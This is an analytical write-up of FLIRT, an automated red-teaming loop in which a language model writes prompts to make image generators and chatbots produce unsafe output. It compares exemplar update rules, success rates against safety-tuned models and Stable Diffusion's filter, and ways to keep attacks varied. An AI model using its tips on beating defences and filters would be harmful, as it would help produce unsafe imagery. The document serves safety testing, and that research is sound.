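The list is likely to reach the limit of four turns without a change often. If each turn had a 10% chance of producing a prompt good enough to enter, the chance of four turns without a change would be 0.9⁴, or 66%. Even if half of all turns produced one, the chance would still be 6%. So Scoring-LIFO probably behaves more like LIFO than its name suggests, with the score determining how long a good exemplar stays in the top slot. A longer limit would make it more selective and more likely to get stuck.

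### Exemplar order and recency

Mehrabi and colleagues define the exemplar list as ordered because order matters in in-context learning. But none of their objectives depends on order, since a sum over prompts or pairs is the same however the list is arranged. The scoring rule also compares only five of the 120 ordered lists of four that can be made from five prompts.

Under Scoring, a new prompt takes the position of the exemplar it replaces. In the example, the final list is G, B, E, D. If G had succeeded before E, the list would have been E, B, G, D, with the same prompts and the same total. In both cases D, the weakest of the four, comes last, right before the red LM starts writing.

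Studies of in-context learning suggest that this position is often the most influential. The best-known evidence comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021). One of its test models was a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, the same size as the GPT-Neo model in the main FLIRT experiments, and it also received four examples at a time. When the model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

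Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the input. With three positive examples followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative. When completing factual statements, the model similarly repeated the answers from the four examples more often than was correct, by 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points from the first example to the last.

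*In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) measured the effect more directly, on a model with 6.7 billion parameters. It assigned 100 examples to four groups, gave the model four examples at a time in all 24 possible orders, and estimated how much each example affected accuracy in each position. The average size of an example's influence grew steadily towards the end of the list and was about 2 percentage points greater in the last position than in the first. The estimates also varied most in the last position, so a good example helps most there and a bad one does the most harm.

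These were mainly tasks with one correct answer, whereas the red LM has to add another prompt to a list. The closest evidence comes from two systems that use a language model to improve instructions for other tasks. In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) gave a model a list of instructions and asked it to continue the list. In preliminary experiments, the new entries tended to resemble those near the end.

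Fernando's team sorted the list from worst to best so that the best instructions would have the most influence. The model then produced entries too similar to the last one, so they told it, falsely, that the list ran from best to worst. This seemed to make the new entries more varied. They also left out any instruction nearly identical to another on the list, a check that none of the FLIRT rules includes.

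*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) tested the order of examples in a loop much like FLIRT's, where a model reads earlier instructions with their scores and writes new ones. Sorting the instructions from lowest to highest score gave better final results, and did so faster, than reverse or random order. The paper suggests recency bias as a possible reason. The test was fairly small, with three runs on each of two tasks.

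Showing the model the scores also helped in that experiment, but Fernando and colleagues found that their model did not understand scores and copied entries in response. FLIRT's red LM receives no scores, so an exemplar's position is one of the few ways the loop could signal that some examples are better than others, and Scoring does not use it.

If recency bias affects GPT-Neo's prompt writing, a new prompt's influence under FIFO should fade before it leaves the list, because it enters in the last slot and moves toward the front with each further success. If the top of the stack is the end of the red LM's input, LIFO and Scoring-LIFO change only the last slot. With recency bias, the new prompt in that slot would have more than a quarter of the influence, and the three permanent seeds would constrain the search less than their number suggests. LIFO would also put a weak success such as F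 in the most influential slot immediately.

The over-repetition figures from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the size of the effect. Using them as weights for the four slots changes the average score per exemplar in the final lists as follows:

| Final list | Plain average | Weighted by position |
|---|---|---|
| FIFO: D, E, F, G | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| LIFO and Scoring-LIFO: A, B, C, G | 1.28 | 1.26 |
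| Scoring: G, B, E, D | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Scoring, sorted with the best last: D, E, G, B | 1.40 | 1.44 |

Scoring stays ahead in this example even with its weakest exemplar in the most influential slot. Sorting the list would add about 0.09, less than the 0.15 gap between Scoring and FIFO. The weights come from a different task and model, so they only suggest that order could matter without changing the ranking of the rules.

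In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built the chatbot loop, tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5 nano. For each task they tried ten sets of examples in ten orders. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when the order changed and 2.3 points when the examples changed. On average, the order mattered nearly as much as the choice of examples, but neither effect was close to the extreme case in the GPT-3 experiments.

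Order mattered less, relative to the choice of examples, when the model had to write out an answer. In those tasks the choice of examples had 46% more effect than their order, compared with 9% more in labelling tasks. Writing image prompts is closer to writing out an answer than to labelling, although the written answers in this comparison were solutions to maths problems. *Order Matters* also found that the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another, so "best last" may not work for every red LM and every set of seeds.

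The recency effect may also depend on how familiar the task is. According to *Task Schema and Binding* (2025), order effects of this kind were 43% stronger on tasks where the model had little prior knowledge, though the comparison covered only eight types of task. Prompt writing is also hard to classify as familiar or unfamiliar, because a model trained on web text will have seen many picture descriptions but few lists of red-teaming prompts.

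Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, looked inside Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, while it labelled sentences from twelve examples. Some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the input to another, favoured examples near the end, giving the last roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. Another group of heads worked against the most recent label, and on average the two effects cancelled out. When the researchers disabled 24 of the opposing heads, the model preferred whichever label came last.

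Order can have a large effect in particular cases even when its average effect is zero. Gao and Gao found that reordering the examples changed the odds of the correct label by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the inputs. This matters most for Scoring, which may keep a single arrangement for hundreds of turns. FIFO moves every exemplar at each success, so an unlucky order does not last as long.

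Mehrabi's team did not report a test of exemplar order, so its effect on their results is unknown. A tester could easily measure it by running Scoring several times with the same seeds, sorting the list before each turn in some runs and shuffling it in others. Sorting takes almost no compute and might raise the success rate. But the experience with *Promptbreeder* suggests that it might also lead the red LM to copy its best exemplar more often, which would worsen Scoring's tendency to repeat itself.

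## Attack success and repetition under each update rule

Each cell in the table below gives Mehrabi and colleagues' mean attack success rate over three runs, one for each seed set, followed by the standard deviation between runs. The unique-prompt rate, the share of written prompts that are not repeats, is in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | LIFO | FIFO | Stochastic few-shot |
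|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 85.2 ± 13.5 (57.1) | 69.7 ± 17.9 (97.3) | 63.1 ± 26.7 (94.2) | 54.2 ± 8.9 (40.3) | 33.6 ± 14.2 (97.8) |
| Weak | 79.4 ± 6.5 (71.6) | 68.2 ± 13.8 (97.1) | 61.3 ± 20.2 (96.6) | 61.6 ± 31.5 (46.9) | 34.4 ± 16.3 (97.3) |
| Medium | 90.8 ± 7.6 (30.8) | 56.3 ± 14.5 (95.1) | 49.8 ± 22.4 (96.8) | 54.7 ± 21.0 (66.8) | 23.9 ± 10.7 (98.7) |
| Strong | 84.6 ± 1.9 (38.1) | 41.8 ± 20.3 (91.9) | 38.8 ± 17.2 (96.3) | 67.3 ± 26.7 (33.3) | 18.6 ± 10.7 (99.1) |
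| Max | 41.0 ± 11.9 (88.8) | 34.6 ± 8.9 (96.8) | 33.3 ± 10.3 (97.2) | 46.7 ± 21.4 (47.3) | 14.1 ± 9.9 (98.0) |

Scoring had the highest success rate on every target except Max, where FIFO led with 46.7%. All four rules beat stochastic few-shot on every target. But Scoring and FIFO repeated many prompts. Scoring's best result, 90.8% on Medium, came from runs in which fewer than a third of the prompts were unique. The other two rules and stochastic few-shot rarely repeated a prompt.

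### Success against the safer variants

The safer variants did much worse against the loop than against I2P, the fixed list of prompts that Schramowski and colleagues used. On I2P, 19% of Medium's pictures were unsafe, 13% of Strong's and 9% of Max's. Against the loop with the Scoring update rule, the figures were 90.8%, 84.6% and 41.0%.

Learning from successes explains only part of this difference. Most of the I2P prompts look ordinary, while the red LM is explicitly instructed to produce inappropriate content.

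Stochastic few-shot is a better point of comparison because its red LM had the same instructions but no feedback loop. Few-shot's success rate fell from 33.6% on plain Stable Diffusion to 18.6% on Strong, and LIFO's fell from 63.1% to 38.8%. Scoring's barely changed, from 85.2% to 84.6%. So the defence worked roughly as intended against few-shot and LIFO, but had little effect on Scoring until the Max setting.

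This fits how the rules work. Most of LIFO's list stays fixed, but Scoring's whole list adapts to the target, so on Strong the red LM soon imitates prompts that Strong fails to suppress. Scoring also needs to find only a few weaknesses to keep its success rate high, because it can return to them for the rest of the run. On Strong, 62% of its prompts were repeats.

### Gaps between rules and between seed sets

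With only three runs per cell, a standard deviation is easier to interpret as a range. For any three numbers, the gap between the highest and the lowest is between 1.7 and 2 times the standard deviation. LIFO's standard deviation on plain Stable Diffusion is 26.7, so its best and worst seed sets were 46 to 53 points apart. The gap was 55 to 63 points for FIFO on Weak and less than 4 points for Scoring on Strong.

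The next table compares the rules in pairs. The last column lists the targets where the two rules' averages differ by more than either rule's standard deviation.

| Comparison | Gap in success rate (points) | Targets where the gap exceeds the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring over few-shot | 27 to 67 | all five |
| Scoring-LIFO over few-shot | 21 to 36 | all five |
| LIFO over few-shot | 19 to 30 | all five |
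| FIFO over few-shot | 21 to 49 | all except Weak |
| Scoring over Scoring-LIFO | 6 to 43 | Medium, Strong |
| Scoring over LIFO | 8 to 46 | Medium, Strong |
| Scoring over FIFO | −6 to 36 | plain, Medium |
| FIFO over LIFO | −9 to 29 | Strong |
| Scoring-LIFO over LIFO | 1 to 7 | none |

The loop's advantage over few-shot is fairly well supported. Scoring clearly beats the other rules on Medium, but on plain Stable Diffusion its 22-point lead over LIFO is smaller than LIFO's spread. FIFO's lead on Max is also well within the spread, so it is weak evidence that FIFO is the best rule against a strong defence.

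The results don't clearly distinguish FIFO from LIFO. FIFO was ahead on four targets, but by only 0.3 points on Weak, and only the gap on Strong exceeds the spread. Even that gap is only about 1.3 times the typical spread, while a conventional significance test with three runs per rule would require roughly 2.3 times.

These comparisons may be too cautious, because every rule used the same seed sets. If Set 2 lowered every rule's success rate by 20 points, the standard deviations would be large even if the rules ranked the same in every set. Comparing the rules within each seed set would be better, but Mehrabi and colleagues published individual results only for Scoring. Scoring-LIFO beat LIFO on all five targets, so it may have a small real advantage.

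### The number of different successful prompts

A tester usually wants to find many different failures, but the success rate does not measure their variety. If one seed produced an unsafe picture 90% of the time, submitting it 1,000 times would give a success rate of about 90%, but the tester would learn only how reliably that seed works.

Simple repetition has also complicated comparisons of attacks on chatbots. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method had up to 392 attempts at each request and needed only one to work, while the second had a single attempt. In their own test, they sent unmodified requests 50 times each to a Llama 2 chatbot and got a success rate of 83%. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised attacks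 on the same chatbot, although it used a different judge.

The FLIRT comparison avoids this problem because every prompt gets one picture and counts once. However, Mehrabi and colleagues do not report how many different prompts succeeded, though their two percentages put limits on that number.

Suppose a run of 1,000 turns contains S successes and U different prompts. Each different prompt that never worked accounts for at least one of the 1,000 − S failures. The number of different prompts that worked at least once, D, therefore satisfies

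U − (1,000 − S) ≤ D ≤ the smaller of U and S

On plain Stable Diffusion, Scoring had 852 successes, 148 failures and 571 different prompts per 1,000. At most 148 of the 571 can have failed every time, so at least 423 worked. The upper limit is 571. The same calculation works on averages over three runs, and gives the following limits for the main experiments:

| Target | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | LIFO | FIFO | Stochastic few-shot |
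|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 423–571 | 670–697 | 573–631 | 0–403 | 314–336 |
| Weak | 510–716 | 653–682 | 579–613 | 85–469 | 317–344 |
| Medium | 216–308 | 514–563 | 466–498 | 215–547 | 226–239 |
| Strong | 227–381 | 337–418 | 351–388 | 6–333 | 177–186 |
| Max | 298–410 | 314–346 | 305–333 | 0–467 | 121–141 |
| Average | 335–477 | 498–541 | 455–493 | 61–444 | 231–249 |

The limits are narrow for the methods that rarely repeat themselves and wide for the others. A lower limit of 0 only means that the percentages give no useful minimum.

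The ranking changes considerably when only distinct successes are counted. On plain Stable Diffusion, Scoring drops from first place to third, behind Scoring-LIFO and, by a very small margin, LIFO. On Medium, Scoring had nearly four times the success rate of stochastic few-shot, but it may not have found more distinct successes. Averaged over the five targets, Scoring-LIFO comes first even if its true number is at the bottom of its range and every other method's is at the top.

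Scoring could still be ahead on Max and on Weak, where its range extends above Scoring-LIFO's. These limits also apply only to these runs, and the order might differ with another three seed sets.

Few-shot looks slightly worse in this table than it should because the count leaves out any successes among the prompts in its pool. But a tester with a fixed budget would have to use part of it to generate that pool.

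A varied set of successful prompts is also useful against targets other than the one it was found on. Mehrabi and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded under Scoring on one target and tried them on the others. Of the prompts found on Strong, 99.4% also worked on plain Stable Diffusion and 97.9% on Medium, but only 55.6% on Max. A tester could therefore search on a well-defended model and reuse most of the results on weaker ones.

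Max is an exception to this pattern, since only 62.7% of the prompts found on Max worked on Strong, the weaker defence. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since the same prompt can produce a different picture each time. Generating a second picture from each prompt on its original target would show how often this happens, but the results table lists 100% for each target's own prompts because they were chosen for having succeeded on that target.

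### What counts as a unique prompt

Mehrabi and colleagues define diversity as the percentage of unique prompts that are "not repetitive". This could mean the number of different prompts, as assumed in the calculation above, or the number that the red LM wrote exactly once. If a run consists of prompts A, A, A and B, the first reading gives 50% and the second gives 25%.

The lower limits hold under both readings, but the upper limits are higher under the second because each repeated prompt adds one more distinct prompt to the total. For Scoring on plain Stable Diffusion, the upper limit rises from 571 to 785, above Scoring-LIFO's 697. The total could approach 785 only if almost every repeated prompt occurred exactly twice, which seems unlikely because Mehrabi and colleagues attribute the repeats to the red LM repeatedly returning to a prompt that works.

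The definition also leaves unclear how different two prompts must be to count as unique. If the program checked only for identical text, "a tram in the rain" and "a tram in heavy rain" would both count. A run could then have a unique-prompt rate near 100% and still consist mostly of small variations on one scene.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measures variety by meaning instead. It reports three runs in which training made one language model better at attacking another. The average distance between the embeddings of attacks written for the same purpose fell from 0.22–0.24 to about 0.14, while attacks continued to succeed. An exact-match count might not have shown this change. The result suggests that attackers can lose variety whether they learn through their weights or through a list of examples.

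The simplest remedy for exact repeats is to discard them before generating a picture. Perez and colleagues kept sampling questions for chatbots until they had the number of unique ones they wanted, so repeats required a little extra text generation but never reached the target. The same check would save a lot of work in an image loop, where generating the picture is usually the slow part. In the Medium runs with Scoring, about 69% of the pictures came from repeated prompts.

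### BLOOM and Falcon as the red LM

Mehrabi and colleagues repeated the comparison with BLOOM, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, in place of GPT-Neo. They used only Set 1, the detailed seeds, so each cell below shows the success rate from a single run, with the unique-prompt rate in brackets.

| Target | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | LIFO | FIFO | Stochastic few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
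| Stable Diffusion | 85.5 (90.5) | 73.5 (95.5) | 71.8 (96.1) | 63.3 (83.9) | 41.4 (97.8) |
| Weak | 86.6 (3.9) | 66.7 (96.9) | 66.8 (95.1) | 78.8 (3.1) | 38.0 (95.8) |
| Medium | 69.2 (61.6) | 53.7 (96.7) | 50.0 (95.5) | 38.0 (12.2) | 23.4 (97.9) |
| Strong | 55.0 (79.1) | 38.8 (95.4) | 32.5 (96.3) | 42.3 (25.5) | 19.2 (97.9) |
| Max | 38.0 (25.5) | 25.3 (96.5) | 21.9 (95.4) | 28.7 (43.6) | 16.6 (97.0) |

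Scoring had the highest success rate on all five targets, this time including Max. With GPT-Neo and the same seeds, Scoring reached 86.8% on Strong, compared with 55.0% here, so the choice of red LM can greatly affect success against a defended target. On Weak and Max, the two red LMs were within 2 points.

Scoring repeated prompts far more on Weak than on plain Stable Diffusion. On plain Stable Diffusion, 90.5% of its prompts were unique, and between 760 and 855 different prompts succeeded, more than for any other method. On Weak, with the same red LM and seeds, only 3.9% were unique, so Scoring found at most 39 different successful prompts despite a success rate of 86.6%. Few-shot had a success rate of only 38.0% on Weak but found at least 338 different successful prompts.

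These extreme cases suggest that the averages in the main experiments may combine very different runs. Scoring's 57.1% unique-prompt rate on plain Stable Diffusion could come from three runs with moderate repetition, or from two varied runs and one that got stuck. Mehrabi and colleagues give no standard deviation for this rate, so readers cannot tell which. A tester who runs the loop only once should look at the prompts before relying on the success rate.

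The loop can also get stuck on a prompt that does not work very well. With FIFO on Medium, only 12.2% of the prompts were unique, and the success rate was 38.0%. Failed attempts do not clear copies of a prompt from the list, so the red LM may keep imitating them until it happens to write a different prompt that works.

Falcon, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave the most encouraging result for Scoring. Its success rate was 82.2% and 98.1% of its prompts were unique, so between 803 and 822 different prompts succeeded. A high success rate under Scoring therefore does not always come with less variety, and the trade-off seems to depend on the red LM. Falcon is more than twice the size of GPT-Neo and may be better at varying a scene. But this is one run with one seed set, and BLOOM's results show how misleading a single run can be.

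### Runs with the image filter on

Mehrabi and colleagues switched off Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker for the main experiments. In a further test, they switched it on for all five targets, with GPT-Neo as the red LM and the Set 1 seeds. The checker turns each finished picture into an embedding, compares it with embeddings of a fixed set of unsafe topics, and withholds the picture if it is too similar to any of them.

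The second column below gives Scoring's success rate without the filter on the same seeds. This is a fairer baseline than the rate in the main table, which averages over all three sets and would make the filter appear to slightly raise Scoring's success on plain Stable Diffusion.

| Target | Scoring, filter off | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | LIFO | FIFO | Stochastic few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
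| Stable Diffusion | 93.2 | 86.3 (43.3) | 48.7 (98.8) | 45.7 (97.4) | 25.7 (95.0) | 33.2 (98.8) |
| Weak | 84.7 | 79.6 (19.5) | 46.1 (99.4) | 48.2 (97.3) | 80.9 (5.8) | 29.5 (95.9) |
| Medium | 82.0 | 57.3 (63.5) | 40.0 (99.0) | 40.0 (97.5) | 17.3 (52.6) | 14.2 (97.9) |
| Strong | 86.8 | 55.0 (89.3) | 36.9 (98.9) | 37.6 (97.9) | 11.9 (90.8) | 12.2 (100.0) |
| Max | 36.2 | 23.4 (90.6) | 26.2 (97.0) | 28.3 (98.6) | 77.7 (17.5) | 8.0 (98.7) |

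The filter lowered Scoring's success rate on every target, by 5 to 32 points. The drop was smallest on plain Stable Diffusion and Weak, where more than half of Scoring's prompts were repeats. It was largest on Strong, where nearly 90% of the prompts were unique. Perhaps the search happened to settle on a prompt that could pass the filter in the first two runs, but not in the others.

The filter's limited scope helps explain why so much gets through. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, measured the Stable Diffusion filter only on sexual content, the only category in its results that the filter is meant to cover. On AI-generated pictures, the filter's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 0.727 out of 1. A search can therefore succeed by moving towards violence or gore, which Q16 still flags, or by finding nude pictures the filter misses.

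FIFO's success rate depended almost entirely on whether it kept repeating the same prompts. It did so on Weak and Max, where its success rates were about 80%. On the other three targets its success rate stayed below 26%, and on Strong it was slightly lower than stochastic few-shot's.

The Max run shows that a high success rate can be misleading. With the filter on, FIFO had by far the highest success rate against the strongest defence, at 77.7%, but it found at most 175 different successful prompts. LIFO succeeded only 28.3% of the time but found at least 269. A developer would still want to know about a prompt that defeats both the defence and the filter so reliably, but repeating one such prompt would be enough to produce FIFO's success rate.

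LIFO and Scoring-LIFO were much steadier. Their unique-prompt rates stayed above 90% on every target in the main experiments, with BLOOM and with the filter on. Keeping three different seeds in the list seems enough to stop the red LM from copying a single prompt.

### The same rules against text models

The loop needs little change to test a text model. Mehrabi and colleagues used GPT-Neo as both the red LM and the target, with new seeds and the ToxiGen classifier to detect toxic replies. Scoring-LIFO had the highest success rate at 52.4%, followed by Scoring at 50.9%, LIFO at 46.2%, FIFO at 38.8% and stochastic few-shot at 9.9%.

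All four rules produced mostly unique prompts in this test, from 84.8% for Scoring to 95.3% for Scoring-LIFO. Scoring-LIFO found between 477 and 524 different successes, while few-shot found 99. Its lead over few-shot was proportionally larger than on images, but the ranking of the four rules is based on only one run of each.

Li and colleagues independently tested all four rules as baselines for their own chatbot loop, using GPT-3.5 as the red LM and seven text models as targets. FIFO had the highest average success rate at 47%, followed by Scoring at 45%, while LIFO and Scoring-LIFO both reached 32%. Scoring again did well, but Scoring-LIFO no longer outperformed FIFO.

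The results for variety were even more different. Li and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between the prompts' embeddings, so a higher number means that the prompts differ more in meaning:

| Rule | Average success rate | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 47% | 0.19 |
| Scoring | 45% | 0.46 |
| LIFO | 32% | 0.14 |
| Scoring-LIFO | 32% | 0.20 |

LIFO almost never repeated a prompt in Mehrabi and colleagues' experiments, but its prompts were the least varied here. Scoring's were the most varied by a wide margin, and a measure of shared word sequences gave the same order. The two results for LIFO could differ because they measure different things. Its three permanent seeds may keep new prompts close to the same few subjects even if no two are identical. If so, the count of different successes overstates the variety of LIFO's and Scoring-LIFO's successes.

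The measures explain Scoring's result less easily, since copies of one prompt would score badly on both. The red LM is a more likely cause, because GPT-3.5 is far more capable than GPT-Neo and may be better at writing new prompts from a strong set of examples, as Falcon was.

Both sets of target text models are old, and newer ones are harder to break. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of only 9.8% to 12.8% for FLIRT on three later chat models that also accept images.

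## Rewarding varied prompts

### How copies of one prompt fill the list

The Scoring strategy produces repeated prompts partly because attack effectiveness does not penalise duplicates. In the earlier example list, A scores 1.1, B 1.6, C 0.9 and D 1.2. Suppose the red LM writes B three more times and each new picture also scores 1.6. The copies replace C, then A, then D. The total rises from 4.8 to 5.5, 6.0 and then 6.4, and the list now holds four identical exemplars.

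This can happen quickly. If one prompt in 20 were a copy of B, it would take 60 turns on average to get three copies, and probably fewer, because each copy in the list makes the red LM more likely to write another. After that, only a prompt that scores above 1.6 can enter. Repeating B also gives it more chances to get a higher-scoring picture by luck. If a fifth copy scored 1.8, it would replace one of the others, and the list would still contain only copies of B.

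### The diversity objective

To counter this, Mehrabi and colleagues added the diversity objective, which measures the difference between two exemplars as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common:

O_Div(X) = Σ [1 − Sim(x_l, x_j)], summed over all pairs of exemplars

The researchers kept the weight of attack effectiveness, λ1, at 1 and varied the weight of diversity, λ2. If each of the six pairs in the example list differs by 0.6, the list starts with a diversity of 3.6. The first copy of B adds 0.7 to the effectiveness score but lowers diversity by 0.6, because B and its copy are identical. The program therefore rejects the copy if 0.6 × λ2 is greater than 0.7, that is, if λ2 is above about 1.17.

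Later copies are easier to keep out because each one creates more identical pairs:

| List after the copy enters | Effectiveness | Diversity | λ2 needed to refuse the copy | λ2 needed if diversity is an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (start) | 4.8 | 3.6 | – | – |
| A, B, B, D | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.17 | 7.0 |
| B, B, B, D | 6.0 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 2.5 |
| B, B, B, B | 6.4 | 0.0 | 0.22 | 1.33 |

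At λ2 = 0.5, for example, one copy of B would enter the list but a second would not. So a fairly small weight is enough to stop copies from filling the whole list, but keeping out every copy takes a larger one.

The last column is there because Mehrabi and colleagues describe the objective as the "averaged" difference between pairs, but their formula sums the differences. With six pairs, the average is one-sixth of the sum, so λ2 has to be six times as large to have the same effect. A tester who copies λ2 from the paper's experiments without knowing which version was used could weight variety far too heavily or too lightly. The sum is also easier to reuse with longer lists. In this example, the first copy lowers the objective by 0.6 × λ2 however many exemplars there are, whereas with an average the reduction shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

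The objective can also let in weaker prompts. When a newcomer y replaces exemplar x_k, the score changes by

s(y) − s(x_k) + λ2 × [D(y) − D(x_k)]

where s is a prompt's effectiveness score and D is the sum of its differences from the three exemplars that stay. Suppose a new prompt scores only 0.8 but differs by 0.9 from each of A, B and D. Replacing C with it lowers effectiveness by 0.1 and raises diversity by 0.9, so it gets in once λ2 exceeds about 0.11. Every newcomer must still produce an unsafe picture before the program considers it. But a large λ2 could keep a harmless seed in the list for the whole run, just because it is unlike the others.

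### More variety, less success

Mehrabi and colleagues tested a range of λ2 values on all five targets. Raising λ2 increased the share of unique prompts but lowered the attack success rate. They presented the results as graphs and emphasized the trend rather than particular values. They consider this trade-off useful because a tester can choose how much success to give up for more variety.

The search can find more different successful prompts even if its success rate drops. On plain Stable Diffusion, Scoring without the diversity objective found at most 571 different successful prompts per 1,000 turns. If some value of λ2 lowered the success rate to 70% but raised the unique-prompt rate to 90%, 1,000 turns would produce 900 different prompts, and at least 600 of them would succeed because at most 300 could fail. Most testers would prefer that run.

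The objective acts only on the four exemplars in the list, while the unique-prompt rate in the graphs counts repeats among everything the red LM writes. Even if the list holds four very different prompts, the red LM can still write one of them, B, on each of the next 100 turns. The program would reject all 100 copies and the list would stay just as varied, but the unique-prompt rate would fall sharply. Varied exemplars should make this less likely, since B is only one of four patterns to imitate, but they cannot rule it out.

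Falcon rarely repeated a prompt on plain Stable Diffusion, even though Scoring had no reward for diversity in that run. How much λ2 helps probably depends on how strongly the red LM tends to copy.

A more direct approach would compare each new prompt with everything the red LM has already written. Some reinforcement-learning methods reward novelty this way, including those in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) and *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025). FLIRT could do the equivalent by adding a prompt to its list only if the prompt differed from every earlier success by some minimum amount.

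### Ways of measuring variety

The unique-prompt rate is easy to calculate but may miss near-copies. Self-BLEU is better at detecting them because it measures how much of each prompt's wording also appears in the other prompts. Scores range from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more overlap.

The score depends on the length of the word sequences compared. "A boat on the lake" and "a lake on the boat" share all five words, but only one of their four two-word sequences. *PersonaTeaming* bases its main diversity score on single words, while Hong and colleagues average over sequences of two to five words, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

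A low Self-BLEU can also come from prompts that do not work. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), which compares ways of training a language model to attack others, includes a method whose prompts overlap very little but have a success rate of only 7.36%. Measuring variety only among the successful prompts avoids this problem.

FLIRT's diversity objective uses embedding distance, which compares meaning instead of wording but is sensitive to length. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, attacks on the same topic from an untrained model were on average 0.24 to 0.26 apart for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 apart for the longest third. A method whose prompts grow longer may therefore appear to lose more variety than it does.

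If the same holds for image prompts, FLIRT's diversity objective slightly favours short exemplars. The experiments with seed prompts suggest that detailed exemplars work better, so part of the fall in success at high λ2 might come from a loss of detail rather than from variety itself. Recording the average exemplar length at each value of λ2 would be a simple way to check.

Embedding distance also doesn't separate what a prompt is about from how it gets its result. Quaye and colleagues note that earlier work uses "prompt diversity" to mean both the variety of the attacker's goals and the variety of content and phrasing. A search could find many ways of producing nudity and never try violence, or cover all seven categories of unsafe content with a single trick.

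For example, nearly all successful prompts from P4D, a method that uses a model's internals to alter existing prompts, relied on just two strategies. Yet P4D looks very varied when scored by the average similarity between its prompts, which Chin and colleagues measured at 0.296, slightly lower than the 0.305 for the original user-written prompts. The variety came from the subjects of the prompts P4D started with.

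For image generators, variety in the images matters as well as variety in the prompts. *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two existing reinforcement-learning methods on nudity. Adding rewards for novel prompts raised the diversity of the prompts' meaning from 0.095 to 0.474, but raised the diversity of the images only from 0.338 to 0.418.

### Counting distinct strategies

The number of different strategies that work is probably closest to what a developer wants to know, because 100 paraphrases of one trick reveal only one weakness. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a separate strategy.

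Chin and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3-70B, compare each failed request for nudity with the rewritten version that succeeded and name the strategy that made the difference. In the first pass, the model could invent labels freely. The researchers then dropped any label with fewer than three examples, and the model labelled everything again from the shortened list.

They report both the number of strategies and an "effective number", which gives less weight to rare ones. Their published counts match the usual formula:

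effective number = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is the share of successful prompts that use strategy i. If five strategies are equally common, the effective number is 5. If one of the five accounts for almost everything, it is close to 1.

| Method | Successful prompts per strategy | Strategies | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICER with fixed exemplars | 124, 28 | 2 | 1.61 |
| P4D | 130, 69, 4, 3 | 4 | 2.21 |
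| FLIRT | 99, 71, 6, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.38 |
| ICER with its growing memory | 58, 46, 29, 12, 11, 10, 9 | 7 | 5.41 |

FLIRT used the Scoring rule here and the same red LM as ICER, so a better language model does not explain the gap between them. Two strategies accounted for 170 of FLIRT's 178 successful prompts. Its effective number was still higher than that of ICER with fixed exemplars, which suggests that updating the list adds some variety, although the two methods differ in other ways. In the cleaner comparison, between the two versions of ICER, the memory more than tripled the effective number.

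ICER's lead depends heavily on how finely the labels divide the strategies. Chin and colleagues say that three of its seven strategies are variants of the one that dominated with fixed exemplars. Judging by the labels, these are the three most common. Counting them as one strategy lowers ICER's effective number from 5.41 to 2.42. Merging the two corresponding labels for FLIRT lowers its number from 2.38 to 2.09, so ICER's lead shrinks from 3.03 to 0.33.

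The data for Ring-A-Bell, another method in the comparison, are also inconsistent. Its published effective number is 2.56, but the listed counts give 1.17. The figures in the table above do match their counts.

### Whether success and variety must conflict

Recent experiments on chat models help show whether a search must give up success to gain variety. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack GPT-4.1, and its attacks became less varied during training. They then trained three attackers that differed only in the method meant to keep their word choice random. Each attacker wrote eight attacks for every test request.

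| Training method | Attack success rate | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Embedding distance (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Bonus for randomness | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rebalanced updates | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus for randomness made the attacks more varied on both measures but lowered their success rate by about 10 points. This looks like the same trade-off as in FLIRT, but the attacker gained little useful variety. The researchers read samples of the attacks and found that the bonus had mostly changed surface details, and that all three attackers still relied on a narrow set of strategies. A larger bonus made the attacker's text incoherent.

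Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a reward for variety has to apply to strategies or meaning, because randomness in individual words is not enough. FLIRT's diversity objective partly meets this condition, since it compares the meaning of whole prompts. Sampling more randomly from the red LM, by contrast, would be closer to the bonus that failed.

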